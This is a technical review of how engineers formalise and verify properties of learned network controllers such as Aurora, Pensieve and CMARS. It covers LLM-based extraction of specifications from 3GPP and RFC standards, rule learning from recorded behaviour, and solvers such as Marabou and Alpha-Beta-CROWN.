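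An engineer therefore cannot express full backoff as a relation between this neural network's inputs and its output. Full backoff is a property of the whole control loop, which also includes the stored rate, the update rule and a model of how the communication network responds. If the code around the neural network imposes a minimum rate, such as ten packets per round trip, the sender will never back off fully, whatever the neural network outputs.

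A property of the neural network alone can cover only the direction or size of the next change. Amir and colleagues proved one that comes close to the clause. When the sending ratio (packets sent for each one acknowledged) has been at least 2 for ten intervals and latency has stayed near its minimum, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. This is much weaker than full backoff. An output of −0.001 counts as lowering the rate, and at that pace, going from 1,000 packets to one would take about 276,000 decisions. The proof also rules out only runs of five consecutive decisions without a decrease, so a controller could make four increases for every small cut and still satisfy the property.

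The code surrounding the controller must separately handle a total loss of feedback, which a plausible default value can conceal. The browser communication software WebRTC contains a hand-written controller from PCC, the family of algorithms on which Aurora builds. In the source code reproduced on Searchfox, a code search site, one function estimates the rate at which packets get through. If no packets arrived during an interval, it returns the target sending rate. That may be harmless in WebRTC, which calculates loss separately. But if a developer fed a learned controller the target rate divided by this estimate, a dead link would produce a ratio of 1, the same as a link that delivers every packet. The engineer should write a separate property for the surrounding code, for example that the sender falls to one packet per round trip within *m* intervals of the last acknowledgement, and check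 it with tools for conventional software.

### From physical quantities to input numbers

Standards give loss as a percentage and time in milliseconds, but a neural network receives numbers that a developer has scaled or encoded. Pensieve, for example, receives the previous bitrate as a fraction of the highest bitrate, 4,300 kbps, so 750 kbps becomes about 0.17. If an engineer typed 750 into a query, the tool would analyse an input that can never occur.

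In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call this the embedding gap. Part of the difficulty is that some input numbers correspond to nothing in the world. If a developer encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a tool that searches the whole range may return a counterexample at 0.97. Restricting the search to 0 and 1 avoids the problem but slows verification further with each such input added.

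Converting a loss limit into a bound on Aurora's sending ratio, ρ, can easily go wrong because papers describe the ratio differently. Jay and colleagues define ρ as packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, so loss equals 1 − 1/ρ. Under that definition, 30% loss corresponds to a ratio of 1.43, and a ratio of 2 means that half the packets were lost. Amir and colleagues describe the same input as the sending rate divided by the rate at which packets arrive, which can also rise when packets are waiting in a queue. Zangooei and colleagues describe it as packets acknowledged divided by packets sent, which would make 30% loss a ratio of 0.7. A threshold copied from one paper into a query for another paper's model could therefore mean something different or nothing at all.

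Cordeiro and colleagues recommend dividing the argument into three statements that can be proved separately. For Aurora they might be:

1. Whenever the last ten sending ratios are all at least 1/(1 − θ), the neural network's output is −*c* or lower.
2. Therefore, whenever loss has been at least θ for ten intervals, the controller divides its rate by at least 1 + α*c*.
3. Therefore, the sender reaches one packet per round trip within *m* intervals, provided that loss stays at or above θ and *m* is at least ln *R* / ln(1 + α*c*), where *R* is the highest rate from which it can start.

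Only the first statement requires a neural network verifier. The second depends on the conversion and the update rule, and the third on the environment model. Writing the statements out shows that they also require a maximum rate *R* and a *k* of at least ten. With a smaller *k*, some of the ten ratios could date from before the congestion began.

The first statement must also let loss vary above θ. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora until they earned similar rewards, then searched for cases of heavy loss in which a copy did not slow down. For some copies, such failures appeared only when the largest recent sending ratio was at least twice the smallest. Checking each loss rate separately, held constant for all ten intervals, would have missed these failures.

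Most tools accept the first statement in a format called VNN-LIB, which Cordeiro and colleagues criticise for having no formally defined meaning. The format also supports only searches for an input that meets given conditions. To prove that the output is always −*c* or lower, the engineer has to ask for an input that makes it higher, and the property is proved if the tool shows that none exists. If the engineer forgets to reverse the condition, the tool will report a compliant case as a counterexample. Vehicle, a newer specification language, lets the engineer state the property in physical quantities, together with the conversion, and generates the low-level query automatically.

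### Detecting a wrong formalisation

A few mechanical checks can find errors in a formula that reviewers miss, and the first is a check for vacuous truth. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a property whose condition never occurs holds for every controller. Suppose an engineer applies the condition "sending ratio at least 2" to a model whose input is packets acknowledged divided by packets sent. That ratio cannot normally exceed 1, so if the engineer has also limited the input to its real range, the tool will find no counterexample and report a proof. To catch this, the engineer can use the tool to search for a run in which the condition is true. If no such run exists, the proof shows nothing about the controller.

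A second check is to apply the property to controllers whose verdict is already known. A sender that stays at 1,000 packets per round trip under any loss must fail. A hand-written sender that halves its rate under heavy loss, and doubles the gap between packets once it reaches one per round trip, should pass. With the first formula above, it may not. Suppose the condition has just been met, and three halvings then clear the congestion. The sender sensibly stops slowing down at 125 packets per round trip. It never reaches one packet within the time limit, so the formula counts this as a violation. The engineer left out "while loss stays high" and can restore it:

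always [ n ≥ k → eventually≤m (r ≤ 1 or loss < θ) ]

With this repair, a single interval of lower loss releases the sender from its obligation until another *k* bad intervals have passed, so a reviewer may want to require several good intervals in a row before the obligation ends.

Useless controllers are also good test cases. A sender that never transmits satisfies all of these formulas, and so does one that always outputs −40 and never speeds up again. The formula for full backoff is still correct, but it needs a second requirement alongside it, such as one that the rate eventually rise once loss has stopped.

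A learned controller can also satisfy a property for the wrong reason. DeepRM, for example, assigns computing jobs to processors and memory. An earlier study had proved that when all resources were free and the queue held small jobs, DeepRM never ranked waiting as the best action. Amir and colleagues then proved that whenever the queued jobs were identical, DeepRM preferred scheduling the second job to waiting, however busy the machines were. The original property was true, but it was not evidence that DeepRM took free capacity into account. Also checking the opposite case, in which no resources are free and waiting is correct, exposes the fault.

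A mismatch between a formula and its prose description is harder to find by running controllers. Amir and colleagues describe poor network conditions as high latency and high packet loss, but the formula for their property on poor conditions keeps latency close to its minimum. They associate that combination with links that have very short queues, which drop excess packets rather than hold them. The formula is reasonable for those links, but it does not cover links with long queues, where latency rises before the link drops packets. A reader who saw only the prose would expect the formula to cover both.

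The best check for this kind of error is an independent second translation. Two engineers work from the same clause without seeing each other's formulas, and a tool then searches for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other. Duke and Fairhurst recommend independent implementations of a congestion control algorithm for much the same reason, because they help show that a specification has no hidden assumptions or ambiguity. Suppose that loss is 40% in nine of ten intervals and zero in the other. One engineer might count consecutive bad intervals and restart the count after the clean one, while the other might average over all ten, get 36%, and require the sender to back off because that is above the 30% threshold. The RFC's wording supports either reading, so the engineers have to agree on one and record the reason beside the formula.

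## Extracting formal specifications from standards automatically

Engineers can translate one clause, such as full backoff, by hand, but a mobile network involves far too many clauses for that. 3GPP's standards grew from 59,258 pages in Release 8 to 195,752 pages in Release 18 by March 2025, according to *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The documents refer to one another, and 3GPP revises them at quarterly meetings, so a model that matches one version soon goes out of date (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*). 3GPP defines its message formats in a formal notation but describes in prose how equipment must handle the messages. Researchers have built tools that turn this prose into a formal model.

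### From prose to a state machine

Most of these tools produce a state machine, which lists the states a device can be in and the transitions between them. Each transition has a starting state, a condition, a next state and any actions the device takes. *RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) gives an example from TCP congestion control. If an acknowledgement arrives while the sender is in exponential backoff, the sender moves to slow start, resets its retransmission timer and sends new packets as allowed.

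*Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecGPT, a typical extraction pipeline. SpecGPT removes headers and tables of contents, then merges short subsections so that each piece of text makes sense by itself. A language model then lists the states in each piece. This is easy for NAS, the protocol between a phone and the core network, because the standard has named states such as 5GMM-REGISTERED. Where a standard has no named states, SpecGPT treats a completed step, such as an established connection, as a state.

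The model then extracts the transitions and quotes the text for each condition and action. Its prompt includes the preceding passage and any cross-referenced sections. Simple rules delete malformed output and invented states such as "Unknown". Five language models do this work separately. People still have to line up their outputs and remove obvious inconsistencies before SpecGPT selects the transitions that a majority of the models found. The researchers compare the result with state machines that experts built by hand, which took more than 210 hours for three protocols.

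### SAGE, Hermes and ensembles of language models

Earlier tools relied on grammatical analysis. SAGE, which Yen and colleagues presented in 2021, tried to parse each sentence of an RFC into a logical formula and flagged those that produced several or none. In the RFC for ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command, it found five ambiguities and six underspecified passages. Once people had fixed these, SAGE generated code that worked with Linux. Hermes, published by Ishtiaq and colleagues in 2024, used a specially trained parser to label states, conditions and actions in 3GPP documents and assembled them into state machines. Hermes could recover only transitions that the text stated in full.

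Zhang and colleagues report that Hermes was correct for 81% of actions and 86% of conditions in NAS. SpecGPT reached 86% and 93%, but it was measured against a different reference answer, so the figures are not directly comparable. In a fairer test, on sentences that Hermes's developers had annotated, language models had an F1 score of 88.9% and Hermes's parser 65.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the tool finds).

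SpecGPT's accuracy at extracting whole transitions varied with the protocol:

| Protocol | What it connects | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS | Phone and core network | 91.9% | 90.4% | 91.1% |
| PFCP | Session control and packet forwarding within the core | 85.7% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| NGAP | Base station and core network | 70.7% | 68.0% | 69.3% |

Individual models tended to produce false transitions more often than they missed real ones, and voting removed many of the false ones. Voting worked less well on NGAP, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more complex and ambiguous in places. In the part of NGAP that manages each phone's connection, 43% of the extracted transitions were wrong.

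Even the NAS score may overstate the tool's accuracy. An extracted condition counts as correct if it shares enough words with the reference, and the voting step measures overlap against the shorter of the two passages. If the scoring works the same way, "the timer expires" would fully match "the timer expires and no emergency call is in progress", and a verifier using the shorter condition would miss the emergency-call exception. The recall figures are also all out of 94, although the NAS reference contains 179 transitions, which suggests the scoring covered only part of it.

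PSMBench, a test set built from 1,580 pages of RFCs on 14 protocols, produced much lower scores. *Drishti* (2026), a paper on auditing 5G core software, reports that the best of nine models reached an F1 of 0.72 for states and no more than 0.38 for transitions. *Drishti* uses protocol knowledge encoded by hand instead of extracting it.

To find out which step causes the errors, Chen and colleagues asked eight models 1,482 questions about 16 protocols, such as which state follows a given message. The models did much better with a correct transition table than with RFC prose, and better with excerpts chosen by an expert than with excerpts chosen by a model. The models therefore make errors both in finding the relevant text and in understanding it. They also struggled to list every path between two states, even with the correct table. The test's limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer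 may partly explain this, since an average answer for PPP, an older link protocol, contains 33 paths of about 12 steps each and would hardly fit.

### Ambiguity, silence and misreading

A transition can be wrong or missing because the standard is ambiguous, because it omits the case, or because the extractor misread it. Dang and colleagues define the first two causes by counting the next states that the standard allows when message *m* arrives in state *s*. If it allows none, the text has a gap, and if it allows two or more, the text has a fork. If it allows exactly one and the extractor returns a different answer, the extractor has misread the text.

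Chen and colleagues describe an ambiguity that Ginesin and colleagues had identified earlier in RFC 9260, the standard for the transport protocol SCTP. Each end of an SCTP connection chooses a number called an initiate tag and sends it to the other end. The other end must copy it into the verification tag of the packets it sends back, so that the recipient can recognise them as genuine.

Suppose endpoint A opened a connection with an INIT message containing its initiate tag, *i*₁. Before setup is complete, an unexpected INIT arrives, apparently from B, containing the tag *i*₂. RFC 9260 requires A to reply "using the same parameters it sent in its original INIT chunk", so A's initiate tag in the reply is *i*₁ again. The reply's verification tag should be *i*₂, because a verification tag repeats the number chosen by the recipient. The quoted sentence does not make this clear, and a reader who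 doesn't already know how the two tags work might reasonably think that "same parameters" covers the verification tag too, and set it to *i*₁.

An implementation based on the wrong reading lets an attacker inject forged packets and hijack the connection. If an extraction tool made the same mistake, a verifier would approve the vulnerable implementation and reject the safe one. Voting among several models might not help, because they can produce the same wrong reading, and the majority result would then hide the ambiguity.

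A core network can end some of a phone's data sessions with a command that lists them by number. Dang and colleagues found that the standard has no rule for a listed number whose session is no longer active. OpenAirInterface, an open-source implementation, skips that number and ends the other sessions. srsRAN, another open-source implementation, rejects the whole command and disconnects the phone. A test based on either behaviour would fail the other implementation, although neither has broken a rule.

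Each cause needs a different remedy. The standards body has to narrow an ambiguous clause or add a missing rule, while the tool's developers can correct a misreading themselves. Someone therefore has to read the cited clauses before blaming the tool when its output disagrees with the reference answer.

### Language models as reviewers of standards

Some recent work uses language models to look for faults in the standards themselves. 3GPP's members correct a specification by submitting a change request, which explains the problem and marks the edits. Dong and colleagues collected more than 200,000 approved requests and made a test set from 200 that concerned security. In the hardest task, a model saw only the original wording and had to identify the weakness. Another language model judged whether the answer matched the experts' explanation in the change request. OpenAI's o3-mini found the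 weakness in over 127 of the 200 cases when allowed five attempts. In the other tasks, models outlined a revision for a known weakness or worked out what problem an edit was meant to fix.

Every passage in this test had a fault that 3GPP later corrected, so the score does not measure how often a model would report a fault in sound text. Dang and colleagues found many such false reports when they gave whole specifications to two much newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked for underspecified cases. Only 244 of the 530 reported cases were genuine. In 96 others the models mistook an optional element for a gap, and in 89 they treated freedom that the standard grants on purpose as a fault. One report described a process as underspecified even though it quoted the clause that leaves the process to the operator.

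Dang and colleagues' own tool, SpecLens, gives the model narrower questions. For each procedure, the model checks whether the text specifies when a transition applies, what results from it, the order of events, and whether something must eventually happen. The model then proposes different behaviours that the text would allow. An ordinary program compares these behaviours and discards cases with no observable difference.

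With GPT-5.4 mini, SpecLens reported 197 cases in 36 procedures from six 3GPP and O-RAN protocols. Two experts read 157 of them, and both accepted 145. Dang and colleagues also count the 40 cases the experts did not read as supported, because a code review found that OpenAirInterface and srsRAN handle them differently. This is weaker evidence, since two programs can also differ because one has a bug. Tests on the two implementations, using findings from three language models, confirmed 60 differences in behaviour. In 32 of these, the implementations took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected.

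Language models can find real ambiguities, and a fairly small model given well-chosen questions can produce a more reliable list than a frontier model without them. Nobody knows how many faults SpecLens misses, because no complete list of faults exists. When Dang and colleagues ran SpecLens with three language models, all three found only 5 to 17% of the gaps, so an empty report is poor evidence that a standard is clear.

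### Why extraction seldom reaches a controller's decision

Learned controllers operate within the freedom that standards leave, which Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mistook for faults. In 3GPP's handover procedure, for example, when a phone reports a stronger neighbouring cell, the base station may start a handover or keep the phone. A state machine extracted perfectly from this procedure would therefore contain both transitions and no condition for choosing between them, which Dang and colleagues would count as a fork. A tool that added a condition would create a requirement that 3GPP chose not to impose.

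Standards contain some limits on a controller's actions. The survey *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026) suggests that language models could turn rules on transmit power and scheduling formats into constraints for programs that allocate radio resources. A verifier could use these constraints to detect forbidden actions, but they would not help determine which of two permitted allocations is better or whether a slice has enough capacity.

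State machines are also a poor fit for many controller properties. The ones in SpecLens do not represent duration, and they reduce data to a finite set of symbols. Full backoff, for example, depends on a loss rate, a sending rate and a deadline. Dang and colleagues suggest timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, but a tool would then also have to extract the clocks and their limits from the prose, and RFC 9743 does not provide a deadline.

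The protocols Chen and colleagues studied include one congestion controller, TCP New Reno, whose state machine has four states and 15 transitions. But Aurora has no slow start state and does not need one, so an engineer could not compare it directly with this state machine.

Extraction is more useful for checking what a controller receives. Dang and colleagues found a loosely specified measurement filter that can return data on every device at a base station when the subscriber requested data on a single slice. An xApp that allocates capacity to that slice would act on the wrong measurements, and a proof about its neural network would not reveal the error.

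### Learning a specification from recorded behaviour

Some researchers derive properties from data instead of text. AutoSpec, by Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), fits a decision tree to recorded inputs and outcomes. The tree divides the inputs into boxes with similar outcomes, and each box becomes a rule. One of the datasets comes from an O-RAN testbed, where the task is to predict a base station's throughput from the previous four measurements. For this task, each rule gives a range in which the next measurement should lie if the previous four lie in certain ranges. A verifier can check a neural network against these rules.

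Jin and colleagues compared AutoSpec's rules with human-written ones, such as a rule that a steady rise should continue. The human rules covered about two fifths of the test data and were right for 90% of the cases they covered. AutoSpec's rules covered nearly all the data but were right for only 72%. AutoSpec had the higher F1 score, at 84% against 54%, although a simple grid of equal boxes scored 87%. A neural network that predicted every recorded value perfectly would still break AutoSpec's rules in 28% of the covered cases, so a counterexample may show a fault in the rule rather than in the network.

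AutoSpec also gives each rule a statistical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's true accuracy is no lower than

measured accuracy − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

where N is the number of samples. With 50,000 samples and δ at 0.05, the margin is about 0.55 percentage points. However, this measure of accuracy counts every sample outside the rule's box as a success. A rule whose box contains 100 of the 50,000 samples, and which is wrong about all 100, would score 99.8%. In a test on choosing radio beams, rules from a simpler clustering method were right for only 38% of the cases they covered, yet 99.6% of those rules met their guarantees.

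Throughput predictions can be checked against measured values, but the data for a controller record only what some controller did, which may not be what it should have done. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses established hand-written algorithms as a guide to good behaviour. Its tool, SpecTRA, looks for regions of the input space where two such algorithms both avoid certain outputs. It then groups neighbouring regions into a rule that permits any output either algorithm produced there.

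One rule for Pensieve applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video, the last two downloads each took between 2.8 and 6.6 seconds, and the download before those took between 5.4 and 9.2 seconds. Pensieve must then choose one of the two lowest bitrates. The rule makes sense because the buffer is nearly empty and a slow download could stop playback.

Chaudhary and colleagues learned rules for Aurora from logs of BBR and CUBIC. On the test logs, BBR followed the rules in 81% of the cases the rules covered, and CUBIC in 79%. The original Aurora followed them in practically every case, more often than the algorithms they were learned from. The rules specify only whether the rate may rise, fall or stay the same, so an Aurora that needs 280 decisions to back off satisfies a rule to slow down just as well as a sender that halves its rate each time.

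Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Aurora against properties adapted from those Eliyahu and colleagues wrote by hand. Aurora satisfied the adapted properties in only 5% of the cases they covered. The comparison is rough, because Chaudhary and colleagues had to reduce properties about many decisions to properties about single decisions, and even BBR satisfied the adapted versions only 38% of the time. But the same controller can look almost perfect or very poor depending on where its specification came from.

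A specification learned from behaviour records what a system usually did, which may have been wrong. The first version of BBR failed RFC 9743's criterion on high packet loss, so rules learned from its runs on very lossy links could permit the same fault in Aurora. Adding runs from a second algorithm would not fix this, because SpecTRA permits any output that either algorithm produced. Aurora would tend to satisfy rules learned from its own runs, whether or not it behaved well.

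The data can also omit the most important situations. Chaudhary and colleagues kept only observations within the range on which Aurora models are typically trained. That range is mostly low congestion, so the data are a poor source of rules for full backoff.

Learned rules can still help an engineer find behaviour worth investigating. Jin and colleagues used theirs to find a neural network that predicted a sharp fall in throughput after a steady rise. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements. To turn one into a requirement, an engineer has to justify it on other grounds, such as a clause in a standard or a service-level agreement.

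## Proving a property of a single decision

Once an engineer has written a property, a solver can check it against the policy's neural network. The simplest case is a single decision, in which the network takes one set of measurements and outputs one action. Checking properties of whole sequences of decisions, as Eliyahu and colleagues do with their tool whiRL, builds on the same kind of query.

### The verification query

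Let *N* be the neural network and *x* its input. The engineer wants every input that meets some condition *P* to produce an acceptable output. The solver receives the opposite question:

*Is there an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true?*

*Q* describes the unacceptable outputs, so it negates the required behaviour. Suppose Aurora must output −1 or lower whenever loss has been at least 30% for ten intervals. *P* then requires all ten sending ratios to be at least 1.43 and keeps the other inputs within their normal ranges. *Q* is "the output is above −1".

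The solver returns "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds such an input, which is a counterexample, and "unsat" if none exists, which proves the property. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

### ReLU neurons and case splitting

Without ReLU, a neural network would be a linear formula. The highest value of a linear formula is easy to find because it occurs when each input is at one end of its range. ReLU complicates this by giving each neuron two states. When its sum is positive, the neuron is active and passes the sum on. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero.

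Fixing the state of every neuron makes the network linear and easy to check, but each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases. The smaller CMARS networks that Zangooei and colleagues analysed have 64 ReLU neurons, which allow up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of states, or about 18 billion billion. Solvers avoid checking most of these by showing that many neurons cannot change state within the range being checked.

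A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1

The property is that f(x) is never negative, so the query is whether some x makes it negative. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can produce. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

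This doesn't prove the property, because the range includes negative numbers. It doesn't supply a counterexample either. The value −1 would require the first neuron to output 0, which happens only at x = −1, and the second to output 1, which happens only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic includes −1 because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs.

Splitting the range at x = 0, where the second neuron changes state, gives better bounds.

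| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Bounds on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The bounds rule out negative values in both halves, so the property holds. The bounds in the second row are still loose, since f(x) is exactly 1 for every x above 0, but they are enough to prove this property.

### Three families of solver

Satisfiability-based solvers look for values that meet every constraint in a query. Marabou, the best-known one for neural networks, analyzes the states of the neurons. If the second neuron in the example is inactive, f(x) = x + 1, which is negative only when x is below −1 and so outside the range. If it is active, f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1, which is not negative. Both cases contradict the query, so the answer is "unsat". Marabou can also divide a query into independent parts and work on them in parallel.

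Mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi are general-purpose optimisation programs, which businesses also use for jobs like scheduling. The engineer describes each undecided neuron with a variable *b* that must be 0 or 1. For the second neuron, with output *z*, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ b, z ≤ x + 1 − b

Setting *b* to 0 forces *z* to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces *z* to equal *x*. Gurobi then minimizes x + 1 − z. Adding the last two constraints gives 2z ≤ x + 1 whatever *b* is, so f(x) is at least (x + 1)/2 and cannot be negative. In this case the solver doesn't have to try both values of *b*.

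The third family combines bound propagation with branching, and its leading tool is Alpha-Beta-CROWN. It calculates bounds layer by layer, as interval arithmetic does, but its bounds are straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and this bound again shows that f(x) is at least (x + 1)/2. If the bounds are too loose to settle a query, the tool splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

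The "alpha" in the name refers to a choice of slopes. To prove that f(x) is never above 1, the tool uses a line that stays at or below ReLU(x), which is true of any line αx with α between 0 and 1. With α at 0, the upper bound on f(x) is 2, which is too high for the proof, but with α at 1 it is exactly 1. The tool adjusts these slopes automatically to find the tightest bound. The "beta" refers to a method for including the result of each split in later bounds.

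Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that Alpha-Beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Marabou did not enter. Alpha-Beta-CROWN proved every property in a set of 194 problems about neural networks for computer systems, including some that choose video bitrates as Pensieve does. However, the designers had simplified the networks and properties to suit the competition, so other questions about Pensieve may still be hard.

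### How far to trust an answer

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the neural network on it. An "unsat" answer can't be checked so simply, so the engineer has to trust that the solver has no bugs. This is not a safe assumption for every tool. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for Alpha-Beta-CROWN. To expose solvers that wrongly claim a proof, some of the competition's problems contain hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find. The organisers eventually want solvers to produce proofs with their "unsat" answers.

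Rounding is another source of error. Many solvers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds its results, and two computers may round differently. The competition's organisers therefore run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software. Its input must meet the conditions exactly, but its output may miss them by up to 0.0001. Pensieve and CMARS choose the action with the largest output, so rounding can change the action when the two largest outputs are nearly equal. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than the one required.

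### Point properties and symbolic properties

Zangooei and colleagues distinguish between point properties and symbolic properties. A point property concerns the region around one input point that an engineer has picked. In their example, a policy with two inputs chooses action 0 at the point (0.8, 1.9), and the solver checks that it still chooses action 0 when each input changes by up to 0.1.

Such a check covers only a small share of the possible inputs. In the illustration, the first input can range from 0.3 to 1.5 and the second from 1.0 to 3.5, so each check covers about 1.3% of the possible inputs. Covering all of them would take at least 75 checks. Pensieve has 25 inputs, and dividing the range of each into ten parts would produce 10²⁵ combinations. The engineer would also have to decide what the policy should do for each combination.

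A symbolic property compares two decisions by the same policy without fixing the input or the action. For example, it can require that a small change in any input never causes a large change in the action. The engineer doesn't have to know the right action for either input, which is useful in reinforcement learning, where there are no labeled correct actions.

Amir and colleagues checked Aurora over a whole range of poor network conditions, not just around one point. But their property still specified that the output should be negative, so someone had to know the right answer for that range.

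### How diffRL compares two copies of a policy

Zangooei and colleagues built a tool called diffRL, published in June 2026, to check symbolic properties with existing solvers. It makes two copies of the policy. The first receives an input *x* from the operating range, and the second receives *x* + *s*, where *s* is a small change. If π(x) is the action the policy chooses for *x*, robustness means that

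|π(x + s) − π(x)| < d

for every *x* in the range and every *s* that changes each input by at most ε. The tolerance *d* sets how large a change in the action counts as a violation.

Monotonicity concerns the direction of the change. If the action should rise with one particular input, only that input changes, by between 0 and ε, and the property is

π(x) − π(x + s) < d

The published formula for monotonicity has the two actions the other way round, which would limit how far the action can rise. The paper's explanation and list of queries both show that the order given here is intended. The paper also describes a violation as a change of more than *d*, but the number of queries it reports fits a change of *d* or more.

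Zangooei and colleagues checked these properties on three controllers:

| Controller | Property | Change in the second copy's input | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Capacity utilization | Measured throughput rises | Bitrate falls by three or more levels |
| Pensieve | Rebuffering avoidance | The buffer holds more video | Bitrate falls by three or more levels |
| CMARS | Contention-aware allocation | Demand from other slices rises | Allocation rises by about half the maximum or more |
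| CMARS | Channel compensation | Signal quality falls | Allocation falls by about half the maximum or more |
| Aurora | Ack-driven capacity utilization | The share of packets acknowledged rises | A rate increase becomes a decrease |
| Aurora | Latency-aware capacity utilization | Latency moves closer to its minimum | A rate increase becomes a decrease |
| All three | Robustness | Every input may rise or fall slightly | The action changes by the same margin in either direction |

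Pensieve and CMARS have one output neuron for each possible action and choose the action whose output is largest. Solvers can easily handle a condition such as "output 3 is the largest", which is just a few inequalities. They struggle when any output could be the largest. diffRL therefore creates a separate query for each pair of actions that would violate the property:

*Are there an input x and a change s such that output i is the largest for x, and output j is the largest for x + s?*

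For capacity utilization, one query checks whether Pensieve can choose 4,300 kbps in the first copy and 300 kbps in the second, where measured throughput is higher. Pensieve has six bitrates, and six pairs of them involve a fall of three or more levels, so the property takes six queries. Robustness also rules out upward jumps, so it takes 12. CMARS with 30 allocation levels needs 105 queries for capacity utilization and 210 for robustness. The property holds if every query returns "unsat" and fails if any returns "sat", so checking it in parts gives the same result as checking it whole.

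Each query has a limit of 600 seconds, so a solver running the 210 CMARS queries one after another would need at most 35 hours.

Queries like these apply the same neural network twice, which the first version of the VNN-LIB format could not express. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds this ability and the formal semantics that Cordeiro and colleagues found missing from the first version.

The tolerance makes the monotonicity properties weaker than true monotonicity. Pensieve may lower its bitrate by two levels when throughput rises, for example from 4,300 to 1,850 kbps, without violating capacity utilization. The change in the input is also small, with ε at 0.01 on the scale the neural network uses. Two such rises in a row could lower the bitrate by four levels, from 4,300 to 750 kbps, without violating the property.

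### Results for CMARS

Zangooei and colleagues analysed four CMARS policies with two or three layers of 32 neurons and 15 or 30 allocation levels. The most dramatic counterexample came from a two-layer policy with 30 levels. In a lightly loaded network with few active devices and no recent breaches of the service-level agreement, the policy gave the slice 3 resource units, but it gave the slice 29 when the inputs changed by no more than 0.001.

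CMARS is supposed to use as few resources as possible, so giving 29 units to a slice with hardly any traffic is clearly wrong. However, this exact situation may not be possible. The inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, and one is the number of Internet-of-Things users in other slices. If the maximum is below 1,000 users, a change of 0.001 is less than one user. Even so, a policy whose output changes this much between almost identical inputs might do the same between two realistic ones.

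Another counterexample could matter more to users because the slice was already getting poor service. The queues were about half full, many devices were active, and the slice had recently breached its agreement. A small change in the inputs made a policy with 15 levels cut the allocation from 9 units to 1.

The policies also violated the two monotonicity properties in some unusual situations, which Zangooei and colleagues think were rare in the training data. Adding a layer did not reliably help. The three-layer policy with 15 levels had many more violations than the two-layer one and left more queries unresolved.

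### Results for Pensieve

For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues compared two neural networks, one with 103,174 parameters and one with 27,142, at several points during training. Both earned almost the same reward, but the smaller one produced about 45% fewer "unknown" results. An operator that wants a verifiable policy may therefore be able to use a smaller network with little loss in performance.

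In the larger network, violations of capacity utilization became less common during training, but a few remained at the end. Some queries also changed from "unsat" to "sat" after more training. A proof applies only to one set of weights, so an operator that keeps training a policy after deployment would have to verify it again after each update.

The number of unknown results also depended on how much of the input range the solver had to cover. The solver answered most queries when each input was limited to the middle 60% or 80% of its range. Over the full range, many more queries timed out, especially those about robustness.

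These percentages apply to each input separately, so they make the coverage look larger than it is. Six of Pensieve's 25 inputs show which bitrates are available, and Zangooei and colleagues assume that every bitrate is available. If a proof covers 80% of the range of each of the other 19 inputs, it covers only 1.4% of their possible combinations (0.8¹⁹). At 60%, the figure is 0.006%. Many of the excluded combinations may never occur in practice, so the proofs do not necessarily miss 98.6% of real situations.

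But the query excludes the extremes, which often matter most. Rebuffering avoidance is meant to make Pensieve cautious when the buffer is nearly empty. At 60% coverage, the query leaves out the lowest fifth of the buffer's range, where playback is most likely to stop.

### Results for Aurora

Aurora outputs a number rather than a choice from a list, so its properties don't have to be divided into pairs. In the version Zangooei and colleagues studied, the neural network receives three measurements from each of the last three intervals. It outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the controller draws its action from that distribution.

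A violation occurs when the mean is at least 0.25 in one copy and at most −0.25 in the other. At exactly these values, the chance of drawing a positive action and then a negative one is

Φ(0.25 / 0.5)² ≈ 0.69² ≈ 48%

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. (The paper uses this formula but gives the result as about 40%.) Some reversals would happen anyway because the actions are random. If both means were zero, the chance would be 25%.

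All three solvers proved all three properties when each input was limited to 70% of its range. At 100%, Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN timed out, and Gurobi found counterexamples to all three. Aurora therefore violates each property for some inputs outside the 70% limits.

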